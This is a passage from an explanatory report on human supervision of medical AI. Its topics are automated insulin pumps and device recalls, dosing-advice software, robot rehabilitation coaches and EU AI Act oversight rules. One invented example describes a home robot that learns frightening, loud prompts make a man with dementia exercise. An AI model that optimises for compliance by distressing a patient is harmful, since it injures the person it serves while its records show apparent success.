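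The clinician prescribes the system and chooses its settings. These usually include the background rate of insulin, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, how far one unit lowers glucose, and the target glucose level. Products differ in how many of these a clinic can change and how many the software calculates automatically.

With most systems, the patient still has to enter meals, because insulin given under the skin acts more slowly than food. The pump then suggests a dose:

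dose = carbohydrate / *C* + (glucose − target) / *F* − insulin still active

*C* is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and *F* is the fall in glucose that one unit causes. Maya, an invented nine-year-old with type 1 diabetes, has *C* = 20, *F* = 80 and a target glucose of 120. If she eats 60 grams of carbohydrate when her glucose is 200 and no earlier insulin is active, the pump suggests 3 units for the food and 1 to bring her glucose down to the target, for a total of 4.

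If her clinic enters 15 for *C* by mistake, the pump gives 5 units for the same dinner, and the extra unit lowers her glucose by about 80 mg/dL. Her background rate is 0.5 units an hour, so the pump would have to stop background delivery for two hours to offset the extra unit. A parent who overestimates the meal by 20 grams causes the same problem. The algorithm can reduce the effect of such mistakes, but it can't remove insulin that is already under the skin.

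Patients also replace sensors and pump parts, answer alarms and keep the battery charged. In its notice about Tandem's app, the FDA tells patients to carry backup supplies in case the pump fails. Its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* advises them to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's reading doesn't match how they feel.

Parents and carers can monitor the patient's glucose from their own phones. Dexcom, a sensor manufacturer, offers an app called Follow that shows the glucose level and trend and sounds alerts, but doesn't control the pump.

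### One night with a falling reading

Maya plays football until eight in the evening, and exercise can lower glucose for hours afterwards. In this simplified version of an automated pump, the algorithm forecasts her glucose 30 minutes ahead by extending the latest trend. It halves the background insulin if the forecast is below 100 and stops it if the forecast is below 70. Her father's phone sounds an alert when the actual reading falls below 70.

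| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Forecast for 30 minutes later | Insulin | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 124 | 94 | Half rate | Asleep |
| 1:25 | 99 | 69 | Stopped | Asleep |
| 1:55 | 75 | 51 | Stopped | Asleep |
| 2:05 | 68 | 47 | Stopped | The alert wakes him |
| 2:45 | 92 | 122 | Restarted | Goes back to bed |

The pump stopped delivering insulin 40 minutes before the alert, but that withheld only a third of a unit. This would eventually leave her glucose about 27 mg/dL higher than if the pump had kept running, but most of that difference would come later because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. Meanwhile, her glucose was still falling by 0.7 mg/dL a minute. At that rate it would reach 54 mg/dL, which doctors treat as clinically serious, at 2:25, so her father had 20 minutes to respond.

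He pricks her finger at 2:10, and the meter shows 64, so he gives her juice with 10 grams of sugar. The finger-prick matters because a child who lies on her sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading. Juice given for a false low could send her glucose too high, and the pump would also have stopped her insulin because of the same reading.

### What relatives can add, and what it costs them

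An alert set at 80 would have sounded at 1:50, giving Maya's father 15 more minutes. But on many nights the pump stops such a fall without help. If Maya's glucose drops below 80 on ten nights a month and below 70 on four of them, the higher setting would wake him six more times a month. Those extra alarms would be accurate, but most would need no action, and alert fatigue could make him slower to respond on the nights when she needs juice.

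A child's glucose, a parent's sleep and worry, and the number of alarms may not all improve together. A parent who used to get up every night to check on a child may sleep better with an app, but another may lie awake looking at it.

Researchers could measure the effect of remote monitoring by randomly assigning it to some families who already use the same pump. They would record the child's time below 70, the parents' sleep and worry, and the response to each alert. A comparison between families who choose to share readings and families who don't would be less informative, since the families who share may also count carbohydrates more carefully. If a study introduced the pump and the monitoring app together, researchers would attribute some of the pump's effect to the parent's monitoring.

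A study of adults shows a similar difficulty. *A Scoping Review of Digital Behavioral Approaches to Improve Medication Adherence* describes an app that reminded 30 veterans with type 2 diabetes (median age 66) to take their medicines and sent notifications to caregivers. The veterans took their medicines more reliably (*p* = 0.02), but there was no clear change in A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months (*p* = 0.30). Because the app combined reminders with caregiver notifications, the result doesn't show what the caregivers contributed.

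Supervising a dependent adult from a distance is also harder than supervising a child asleep in the next room. If an elderly man with dementia has the same low blood sugar as Maya, his daughter across town can see it but can't hand him juice. She has perhaps 20 minutes to find a neighbour with a key or get an ambulance. Sona's crisis team had the same trouble turning an alert into help.

The patient can also end this supervision. Dexcom says the Follow app displays "Removed" when the person sharing the readings has cancelled. A teenager may have good reasons to cancel, but a parent who doesn't open the app could mistake the lack of alerts for good news. The parent could make the same mistake if someone has turned off notifications in the phone's settings.

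Sometimes the service itself fails. Pingoru's *Performance Issue* (2026), a copy of Dexcom's status page, records a 71-minute disruption to Follow notifications on 9 March 2026, starting at 5:17 a.m. California time. An outage of that length would have covered Maya's whole episode, from the alert to her recovery. In June 2025, a wider internet outage affected the app for more than two hours, according to Pingoru's *Cloudflare, GCP IAM outage* (2025).

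### When alarms, apps and sensors fail

FDA recall notices show which parts of this supervision fail. The counts below are the totals manufacturers had reported by the date of each notice. They can't be used to compare brands, because the numbers of users differ and a report doesn't prove that the fault caused the injury. The last column is inferred from how each fault works.

| Fault and year of recall | Reported harm | What a relative could notice |
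|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi pumps stop after false blockage alarms (2026) | 1,248 serious injuries | Pump alarm, then rising glucose |
| Omnipod 5 pods leak insulin (2026) | 476 serious injuries | Rising glucose, perhaps with no alarm |
| Abbott sensors read too low (2025) | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | A false low or a false normal reading |
| Dexcom receivers fall silent (2025) | At least 56 injuries | Readings on the screen but no sound |
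| Dexcom apps don't announce a failed sensor (2025) | None | No readings and no alert |
| Tandem's phone app drains the pump's battery (2024) | 224 injuries | Rising glucose after the pump shuts down |

In the Mobi recall, the pump wrongly detected a blockage, suspended insulin and waited until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The Mobi has no screen of its own and signals with a light, sound and vibration, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents. A user who sleeps through these signals gets no insulin from the pump until they wake and restart delivery.

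Stopping insulin protected Maya when her glucose was falling, but it endangers someone whose glucose is normal or high. A pump has no fallback as harmless as the coin toss in Oralytics, so a person has to find out what is wrong.

The Omnipod 5 fault was harder to notice. Some pods had a small tear in their internal tubing, and insulin could leak inside the pod without setting off an alarm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* therefore told affected users not to rely only on alarms. Glucose readings stayed accurate, so a patient or relative could see that the level remained high despite repeated doses and replace the pod. The algorithm could only order more insulin through the leaking tube, until the system gave a general alert that it had limited ability to correct the level.

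Relatives can help much less when the sensor is wrong, because their phones show the same number that the pump uses. With Abbott's faulty sensors, a parent might see a reading of 68 when the child's glucose was 200 and give juice, while an automated pump connected to that sensor would withhold insulin. Only a finger-prick or the child's symptoms would reveal the mistake. None of the seven deaths linked to these sensors occurred in the United States, according to Fox Business' *7 deaths linked to faulty blood glucose monitors*. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers an earlier fault in which Abbott's sensors read too high and could lead patients to take too much insulin.

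In the Dexcom receivers, defective foam or an assembly error could disconnect the speaker, according to RecallCheck's *Dexcom G6 Glucose Receiver*. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* asked users to test the speaker every time they charged the device and to warn everyone who relied on it. It added that a speaker that passed the test could still fail later. A faulty speaker could do more harm in Tandem's t:slim X2, where it could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries for that fault.

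When a glucose monitoring app is silent, a caregiver waiting for an alert can't tell whether the readings are normal or have stopped. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* explains that when certain hardware faults occurred, Dexcom's app ended the session and showed the screen for starting a new sensor, but made no sound. A sleeping parent couldn't have told this from a night of normal readings. Monitoring apps need an alert for missing readings as well as for dangerous ones.

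In another fault, in May 2025, Dexcom's phone app could show an old glucose reading and fail to give alerts. According to the FDA, automated pumps continued to work normally because they received data straight from the sensor's transmitter. Patients relying on the app could therefore miss changes in their glucose while the pump kept adjusting their insulin. Relatives using Follow probably could too, because it gets its data through the patient's phone.

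As with Tessa, a 2024 update to Tandem's app changed the product that people thought they were supervising. Version 2.7 of the app, which is used to view the pump, crashed and restarted repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, making the pump fail. Tandem released a corrected version, but some users still reported drained batteries, and the company issued another in August, five months after the recall began.

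Some faults are in the dosing software. In February 2025, Tandem warned that one version of its pump software could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in the readings and give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA. That October, PlainRecalls recorded a defect in 122,958 units that could cause an unexpected correction dose. A parent might notice the resulting low blood sugar and treat it, but would probably blame dinner or exercise. Finding the cause requires comparing reports from many patients, which is mostly the manufacturer's job.

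### Software that proposes new settings

Clinicians have a more direct role when the software only suggests doses. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) tested DreaMed Advisor in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The software analyses a patient's data and proposes new pump settings. In ordinary use, a clinician approves each proposal before it goes to the patient.

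The six-month trial enrolled young people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who already used pumps. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a review, reports 54 participants in each group, or 108 in total, but *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports a total of 122. One group received dose changes based on the software's advice, and doctors at specialist centres worked out the changes for the other. The software was no worse than the doctors at keeping glucose in range, within the margin set for the trial, and its group had fewer severe adverse events.

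The doctors in the trial adjusted doses more often than most clinics can. The NextDREAM Consortium (2020), which ran the study, reports that patients received new settings every three weeks. Tyler and Jacobs (2020) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* that clinicians typically adjust doses only every several months. The software may therefore help most by making frequent changes practical, provided clinicians can approve them quickly. The trial's comparison of glucose levels can't show how many of the software's bad proposals a hurried clinician would catch.

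Even defining a bad proposal is difficult. Nimri, Piccini and colleagues (2018) compared pump adjustments by 26 physicians from 16 centres with automated ones. In a related study of the same company's software, *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Nimri, Oron and Muller found that physicians' recommendations differed considerably from one another and that the software's advice was similar to theirs. If two specialists would change a setting differently, an override may reflect the reviewer's habits rather than a software error.

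When the software advises patients directly, they review its doses themselves. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of ABC4D, a calculator that adapts its advice to each adult's past results. Participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better with ABC4D. They may have rejected good advice or corrected advice that didn't suit them. To find out, researchers would have to compare results after accepted and rejected doses for similar meals, which is hard with only 33 participants in the analysis.

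### A voice assistant that follows a doctor's rules

A clinician can also approve the rule for changing a dose and let the software make each change. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested this with basal insulin, a long-acting injection that people with type 2 diabetes often take once a day. The voice assistant ran on an Amazon smart speaker and used fixed rules based on medical guidelines.

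Ruth could have used this system if she had needed insulin. Her clinician would choose the starting dose, the target for her pre-breakfast glucose and the rule for changing the dose. Suppose she starts at 10 units, and the rule adds 2 units whenever her three-day average is above 130, up to a maximum of 40 units. Each day she tells the speaker her latest reading and whether she took her insulin, which takes about two minutes. If her average is 172, the speaker tells her to take 12 units. After a low reading, it reduces the dose.

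The trial ran at four Stanford clinics and followed 32 adults for eight weeks. Half used the assistant, and the other half had their usual care and an online log.

| Result | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Reached the glucose goal by eight weeks | 81% | 25% |
| Took insulin as instructed, according to logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
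| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

The assistant made about 117 dose changes in all. Clinicians could follow the data on a web page and altered the instructions once for each of four patients. Three of those alterations were to limits such as the target range or the maximum dose, and one raised the dose. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times, so extra appointments don't explain the assistant's results.

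Frequent dose adjustment probably explains most of the benefit, and a nurse who phoned every few days might have achieved as much. The figures for how often patients took their insulin are less reliable because they come from logs. A patient in the usual care group who injected but forgot to log it would count as having missed a dose. No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but only 16 people used the assistant, which is too few to rule out a risk as high as 17% over eight weeks.

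The clinician's limits also depend on honest and accurate reports. If Ruth misreads 72 as 172, the assistant may raise her dose when it should lower it. The maximum dose limits the harm but doesn't reveal the error.

Dexcom Smart Basal, a newer product, removes some of that risk by using a glucose sensor. The FDA has cleared it for adults with type 2 diabetes who take a common long-acting insulin (Patient Care Online, *FDA Clears First CGM-Integrated Basal Insulin Dosing Optimizer for Adults*, 2025). It combines continuous glucose readings with the patient's logged doses to give daily dosing advice (Shryock, *Dexcom Smart Basal wins FDA Clearance for Type 2 diabetes insulin support*, 2025). That advice can still be wrong if the patient forgets to log an injection.

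Hospitals use dosing software too, with professionals nearby. In a 2025 trial of 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* found that an AI system's doses controlled glucose no worse than those of senior endocrinologists, with no more adverse events. In May 2026 the FDA cleared a cloud version of EndoTool IV, which helps hospital staff dose intravenous insulin. The FDA based the clearance on similarity to an existing product, not on new evidence that patients do better, according to HCPLive (2026). The dosing algorithm is unchanged, but the manufacturer can now update the software centrally, so hospitals will need to know when it does.

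### Why glucose makes supervision easier to judge

In Maya's case, a researcher could measure the time to intervention to within a few minutes. The sensor's record shows when her glucose fell below 70 and when it recovered, and her father's phone shows when the alert sounded. If the family also logged each treatment, the researcher could count how many lows he treated in time. Therabot's staff had no comparable record, because nobody measures a patient's distress every five minutes and clinicians disagree about which messages call for crisis resources.

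Frequent measurement also allows smaller trials. About 108 young people were enough to compare DreaMed's advice with doctors' decisions, because each participant supplied thousands of readings. A trial of whether supervision makes a therapy chatbot safer would need thousands of participants.

That advantage applies only to common outcomes such as time in range, not to severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The recalls involved dangers that a trial of this size would probably not have revealed.

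The record also depends on the sensor's accuracy. If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, a child whose glucose is 220 appears to be at a safe 160, and researchers count her as a success. They need finger-pricks or A1C tests to check the sensor's readings.

A good glucose trace also doesn't show whether the pump or the caregiver was responsible. Maya recovered after her pump stopped delivering insulin and her father gave her juice, but she might have levelled off at 60 without the juice. A reading outside the safe range shows a supervisor that something is wrong, but the remedy may depend on facts that the sensor doesn't record, such as whether the patient has been playing football, has a stomach bug or is wearing a leaking pod.

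Glucose readings also don't show how supervision affects the caregiver. A child whose father gets up four times a night may have the same readings as one whose father sleeps until morning. A clinic that looks only at the readings won't know that the first father is exhausted and may soon sleep through an alarm.

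## Exercise robots and wearable coaches supervised by therapists and relatives

Maya's father could check a doubtful sensor reading with a finger-prick. When software uses a camera to score how well a stroke patient lifts an arm, there is no meter to check the score against, so a supervisor has to compare it with what they see. Physiotherapists have years of practice at judging movement, but a relative watching at home usually has no training in it.

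### How a robot coach scores an arm movement

A stroke often weakens one side of the body, and patients regain movement partly by repeating exercises between appointments. *Design, development, and evaluation of an interactive personalized social robot* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot coach for three arm exercises: bringing a hand to the mouth as if drinking, reaching forward as if to a light switch, and straightening the elbow as if using a cane. A camera system tracks the patient's joints 30 times a second, and software scores each attempt in three ways.

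| Score | What it covers | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Range of motion | Whether the arm reaches its target | When "drinking", the wrist must rise above the top of the spine |
| Smoothness | Trembling or jerky movement | The wrist's acceleration may change direction in at most 20% of the movement |
| Compensation | Whether other parts of the body help out | The head, spine and shoulder must stay within 15% of their starting positions |

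Therapists told the researchers they watch especially for compensation, which can worsen pain. For example, a patient who can't lift the arm may lean back or hitch up the shoulder to get the hand to the mouth. A coaching system that tracked only the hand would praise this movement.

The software combines a neural network, trained on other patients' movements, with 15 rules that the researchers drew from interviews with therapists. It averages the two scores, giving more weight to whichever method has been more accurate. The rules let the robot name the fault, as in "Keep your head straight and do not raise your shoulder", whereas with the network alone it could only report that something was wrong.

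### Fitting the rules to one patient

The 15% limit on compensation was too strict for some patients, whose shoulders moved by about 20% in attempts that a therapist had judged normal. The robot therefore asks each new patient to do the exercise with the unaffected arm and sets personal limits at two or three standard deviations above the average. If the shoulder on the unaffected side moves by 12% on average, with a standard deviation of 3%, the higher limit is 21%, and a movement of 20% no longer triggers a correction.

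Therapists' knowledge informs the rules and the labelled training videos, but no therapist approves the new personal limits. If an old injury makes a patient's "good" shoulder always hitch by 25%, the robot will accept the same fault on the weak side. A therapist could review the limits before the first session, much as clinicians choose the settings of an insulin pump.

Lee and colleagues tested the scoring on recordings of 15 stroke survivors, who had done each exercise ten times with each arm. They trained the network on 14 people and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until each person had been left out once. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of the software's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

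| Method | Before fitting to the patient | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Rules and network combined | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Two therapists who labelled the same videos agreed at 0.78, so the fitted robot matched one therapist about as well as a colleague did. The fitted robot scored 0.82 and the unfitted network 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance. The main benefit of the rules may therefore be that they let the robot tell the patient what to change.

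If the score of 0.82 applied to faulty movements, the software would make about 44 mistakes for every 100 faults it detected correctly. The score doesn't show how many of these would be false corrections and how many would be missed faults. A false correction may discourage a patient, while a missed fault could let the patient practise a harmful movement hundreds of times.

The stroke survivors supplied recordings but never exercised with the robot. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, ten healthy people tested it live instead by acting out faulty movements. The fitted software scored 0.81 and the unfitted version 0.65. A researcher had to signal the start of each attempt, and nobody tested smoothness because a stroke patient's tremor is hard to imitate. Healthy actors also don't have the pain or fatigue that would lead a therapist to end a session early.

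### Therapists and students facing wrong scores

Feedback can be wrong even when it makes clear how to improve, which was one participant's reason for trusting the robot. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested whether people notice when AI assesses an exercise incorrectly. They recruited seven therapists, who had spent an average of 13 years in their jobs, and ten university students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation.

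Participants watched videos of stroke survivors doing the drinking exercise and assessed range of motion and compensation. They then saw an AI system's score with an explanation and could change their answer. Each person assessed eight cases with one kind of explanation and eight with another. The AI's score was wrong for five of the eight cases in each set.

One explanation was a chart comparing the patient's two arms on the three measurements that had influenced the score most. The other added "what-if" statements to the chart, which described how the measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score, for example how much less the elbow would have to bend for "full" range of motion to become "limited". Lee and Chew expected these statements to make people think harder before agreeing with the AI.

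| Fall in F1 score after seeing a wrong AI score | Chart only | Chart with what-if statements |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Students | 18.0 points | 14.0 points |

Wrong scores made both the therapists and the students less accurate than they had been on their own. The students lost about twice as many points as the therapists with the chart and five times as many with the what-if statements. Training therefore seems to partly protect supervisors from wrong scores.

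The students are an imperfect substitute for relatives. A wife knows how her husband moved before his stroke and sees him every day, which may help her spot a mistake. But she may also be tired, or so keen to see progress that she accepts an inflated score.

### Whether explanations help supervisors

The what-if statements seem to have reduced the harm from wrong scores, but it is unclear by how much. By another count, the students rejected 28 more of the 50 wrong scores when they had the statements. If the statements had caused the whole difference, the students' losses should have shrunk by far more than four points. The students may have found the cases in that half of the experiment easier even before they saw the AI's score, so the change in each group's own accuracy is the safer measure.

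The statements also led people to reject more correct scores. The therapists rejected 11 more of the 35 wrong scores (31%) and 6 more of the 21 correct ones (29%). Rejecting more scores of both kinds helped because most of the scores were wrong. If an AI system were wrong in only 10 of 100 cases, the same changes would lead therapists to reject about 3 more wrong scores and 26 more correct ones. These percentages come from very few decisions, but they show why researchers should also test explanations with a system that is usually right.

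The same problem affects the results on trust. Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with the chart and 45 with the what-if statements. Since the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases, Lee and Chew suggest that the statements helped people judge its accuracy. But participants also found the statements more frustrating, and that frustration might have lowered their trust even in an accurate system. The experiment had no condition that gave the AI score without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

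Checking a case with the what-if statements also took time, 80 seconds for the students and 70 for the therapists. If a patient does 30 repetitions at home, a relative working at the students' pace would need 40 minutes to check them all, so in practice most relatives could check only a few.

Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people relied on AI more when they saw what-if explanations with a range of values than when they saw no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case. Greater reliance is useful when the AI is right, but Lee and Chew wanted people to rely less on wrong scores.

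The timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing them only when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one task highly trusting users did worse than if they had seen none. A home coach could apply this by showing reasons its score might be wrong after a relative has agreed with it many times in a row.

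Relatives may also need a different introduction to these systems than engineers would write. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), who study stroke rehabilitation, warn that people with technical backgrounds may find AI explanations easiest to understand. A short set of practice videos, including some with wrong scores, would show a relative what the system's mistakes look like and show the therapist whether that relative can spot them.

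### What a knee surgery trial measured

Trials of AI coaching usually measure how well patients recover. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Assessment and Correction System*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 patients at a hospital in Nanjing, China, to AI-guided training or conventional exercises, with half in each group. All had had surgery to rebuild the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee.

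In the AI group, cameras recorded the patient doing a squat, a lunge, a step over a hurdle and a one-legged stand. The software compared these movements with a standard model and proposed a set of exercises. A therapist then adjusted the proposal for pain, tiredness and stage of recovery. During training, the software counted repetitions and gave spoken or visual corrections, such as a warning that the knees were falling inward. A therapist and a senior nurse supervised every session. The staff who ran the system had about an hour of training, including how to adjust the exercises and monitor safety.

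| Result four months after surgery | AI-guided group | Conventional group |
|---|---|---|
| Lysholm knee function score (0–100) | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| IKDC knee function score (0–100) | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Berg balance score (0–56) | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Range of knee movement | 140.4° | 138.2° |
| Exercise adherence score (15–75) | 63.1 | 61.2 |

The AI group did slightly better on every measure. The difference in knee movement at four months could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), although the paper reports it as significant. Both groups' average Lysholm scores were in the "fair" range.

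The trial can't show that the AI caused these differences. Patients in the AI group were scheduled for 36 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, or 24 to 36 hours in a room with two professionals. The comparison group exercised mostly at home from a manual, with reminders by phone and WeChat. That much personal attention could easily account for a gain of two or three points. *A narrative review of AI-driven stroke rehabilitation systems* (Taghi, Serrien and colleagues, 2026) reports that in large trials where both groups get the same amount of therapy, technology-assisted stroke rehabilitation typically works about as well as conventional therapy.

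Zhu and colleagues measured patients' recovery but not the quality of supervision. They don't report how many of the software's proposals the therapists changed, how often the software corrected a movement the patient had done properly, or how many faults both the software and the therapist missed.

Counting the therapists' changes would have taken little work, since the software produced a first version of each prescription and the therapist confirmed a final one. Having a second therapist watch recordings of some sessions could have provided a detection rate.

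No patient had a serious adverse event, but with only 39 patients in the AI group, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Two professionals were present during training, so the result provides little evidence about the safety of using the same software alone at home.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the system frees therapists for more skilled work, but they did not measure staff time. Taghi and colleagues point out that keeping a therapist actively involved limits how much time such systems can save. Doctors face the same trade-off with AI-drafted messages.

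### A machine that stops when the therapist is absent

Supervision is more urgent when a robot moves the patient's body. *A Multimodal Therapist-Supervised Robotic Gait-Training Platform with Phase-Synchronized Infrared Thermal Biofeedback* (Calabrò, Crespantini and colleagues, 2026) describes Li-Walk, a prototype that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill while a frame supports part of their weight. An AI module recommends settings, but the therapist decides on them and can pause or stop the machine from a touchscreen or a remote control. One of the paper's four authors works for Li-Walk's manufacturer.

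Li-Walk also stops unless the therapist confirms at intervals that they are present, a safeguard similar to one used by train drivers. This prevents a therapist from leaving the room for long, but someone can press a button regularly without watching the patient.

The machine's heat feedback is harder to supervise. Lamps warm the leg in time with the patient's steps, but the prototype has no separate temperature sensor. A stroke can dull feeling in a leg, so the patient might not notice a burn, and the therapist couldn't see the skin's temperature on the screen. Calabrò and colleagues propose excluding people with impaired heat sensation from future tests until there are suitable safeguards.

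Nobody has yet tested Li-Walk on patients. A log of the AI's recommendations is planned but not built, and without it nobody could later count how often therapists rejected them.

### Parents as part of the treatment

*Towards RehabCoach* (2024) describes a phone app with a chatbot that supports stroke patients who exercise at home without supervision. Four patients and five health professionals tried it in a single session. The patients completed more than 93% of the tasks, and both groups found the app easy to use. The test shows that patients can operate the coach, but not what happens when it gives poor advice or a patient stops exercising.

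Two older studies of autistic children gave parents a larger role. Voss and colleagues (2019) tested an app that recognised facial expressions and named the detected emotion for the child, using Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small built-in display. All 71 children in the trial, aged 6 to 12, were receiving behavioural therapy, and 40 also received the glasses. The researchers asked families to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, or eight hours in all.

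Parents had to organise the sessions and take part in them, often as the person whose face the software was reading. This made them unusually well placed to catch errors. A mother knows whether she is angry or only concentrating, so she can correct a wrong label if her child tells her what the glasses showed.

The children with glasses improved 4.58 points more than those without on a standard scale of social behaviour, but differences on the trial's three other main measures were not statistically significant. The scale relies on reports from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses and who also delivered and supervised the treatment. A home treatment like this can end when a company drops a product, and Google stopped selling the glasses in 2023.

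Scassellati and colleagues (2018) placed a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. For 30 minutes a day, each child and a caregiver played games with it about emotions, other people's points of view and the order of events. The robot adjusted the games' difficulty based on the child's past results. Afterwards, the children were better at sharing attention with an adult, even without the robot in the room. The study had no comparison group, so the daily half hour with a caregiver may explain some of the gain.

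Both studies measured changes in the children but not the quality of the parents' supervision. Researchers could measure it by planting errors, such as a wrong label or a game that is far too hard. An occasional wrong label would probably do little harm if the researchers explained it afterwards.

### Supervising for someone with dementia

An adult with dementia may be less able than the child in either study to tell a relative that something is wrong. In an invented example, Arthur, who is 82 and has dementia, lives with his wife, Joan. A small robot with a camera reminds him to drink and leads him through arm exercises. It learns which times and phrases get a response.

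Suppose the robot learns that Arthur responds best to a loud, repeated prompt. He obeys because the voice frightens him, but the software records only that he now exercises every day. Joan can see his face, so she can notice his fear. She should therefore watch for fear, pain and confusion, while the therapist judges the exercises. The students' results suggest that laypeople are easily swayed by a wrong score, so making Joan responsible for checking the scores would be unwise.

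Joan also needs to be able to stop the robot without a password or a phone call. Stopping is safe during an exercise done in a chair. It would be more dangerous if the machine were holding Arthur upright, because it would have to lower him into a seat first. A rule like Li-Walk's, which stops the machine when the supervisor doesn't respond, would keep Joan in the room during the half hour when she might have hoped to rest.

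Supervision is harder in a care home with many devices. If 20 residents each had an assistant that raised three alerts a day, staff would receive one every 24 minutes on average, day and night. Most would probably need no action, so alert fatigue would be likely. Night staff, temporary workers and visiting relatives would need to know how to stop a device, even if only the day team had been trained to use it.

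Designers could learn about such problems early by asking the people who will supervise the systems, but they often don't ask them. In the related field of virtual reality therapy for anxiety, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)* (Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, 2026) found that in more than half of the machine-learning papers, researchers set goals or judged results without involving therapists or patients.

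### Consent and the camera at home

Arthur may agree to use the robot in the morning and have forgotten agreeing by the afternoon. Joan's agreement can't fully replace his, partly because the robot also gives her time to herself. A reasonable practice is to ask him again in simple words before each session, and to treat pushing the robot away or covering its camera as a refusal. The software should record these as refusals, because if it records them only as missed sessions, it may learn to prompt him more.

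Being watched also affects Arthur's relationship with his wife. He might accept a therapist seeing him struggle to lift a cup but not want his daughter to get a daily score on her phone. Relatives need to know about danger, and perhaps whether he has exercised, but not every measurement. Visitors and care workers who come within the camera's range also have an interest in privacy.

Scoring needs little personal information. Lee and colleagues' software scores movement from joint positions, so a similar system could delete the video within seconds. Li-Walk's camera records nothing and sends no images over a network, and the therapist can switch it off.

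But deleting the video makes supervision harder. If Joan reports that the robot keeps correcting a movement that looks fine, a therapist who has only the joint positions can't tell whether the software misjudged the movement or the camera lost track of Arthur's shoulder behind the arm of his chair. Lee and colleagues could measure their robot's accuracy only because stroke survivors had let therapists watch them on video.

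A compromise is to save a few seconds of video when the robot makes a correction or Joan presses a button, let the therapist review the clips each week, and then delete them. The therapist would also need a short random sample of video from ordinary exercise to find faults that the software missed, and Arthur would have to agree to that filming.

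## What laws and regulators require of human supervisors

Joan needs no licence or training to supervise Arthur's robot. Laws on medical AI put most duties on the companies that make these systems and on the clinics and professionals that use them. The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Illinois and Utah each treat human supervisors differently. The main question for each set of rules is whether anyone must prove that supervisors detect errors, or only that a supervisor exists.

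### Five abilities under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (usually the manufacturer) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
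- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last ability is hard to provide for Maya's insulin pump, because stopping insulin can be dangerous too. The manufacturer would have to pair the stop button with a warning and instructions for injecting by hand.

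The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 then requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A clinic therefore has duties regarding the therapist who answers alerts, but Article 26 does not require anyone to prepare Maya's father or Joan, who depend on the manufacturer's design.

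Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider must enable supervisors to be aware of the bias, but the clinic, as the deployer, decides how many messages they must review per hour. Awareness may not help much, since wrong suggestions misled even the AI-trained doctors in the trial that Sánchez describes.

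A clinic can document all five abilities without knowing how well anyone uses them. It could show that a therapist has taken a course and has a dashboard and a stop button, even if she catches only 10% of the system's errors. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and not for insulin dosing. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

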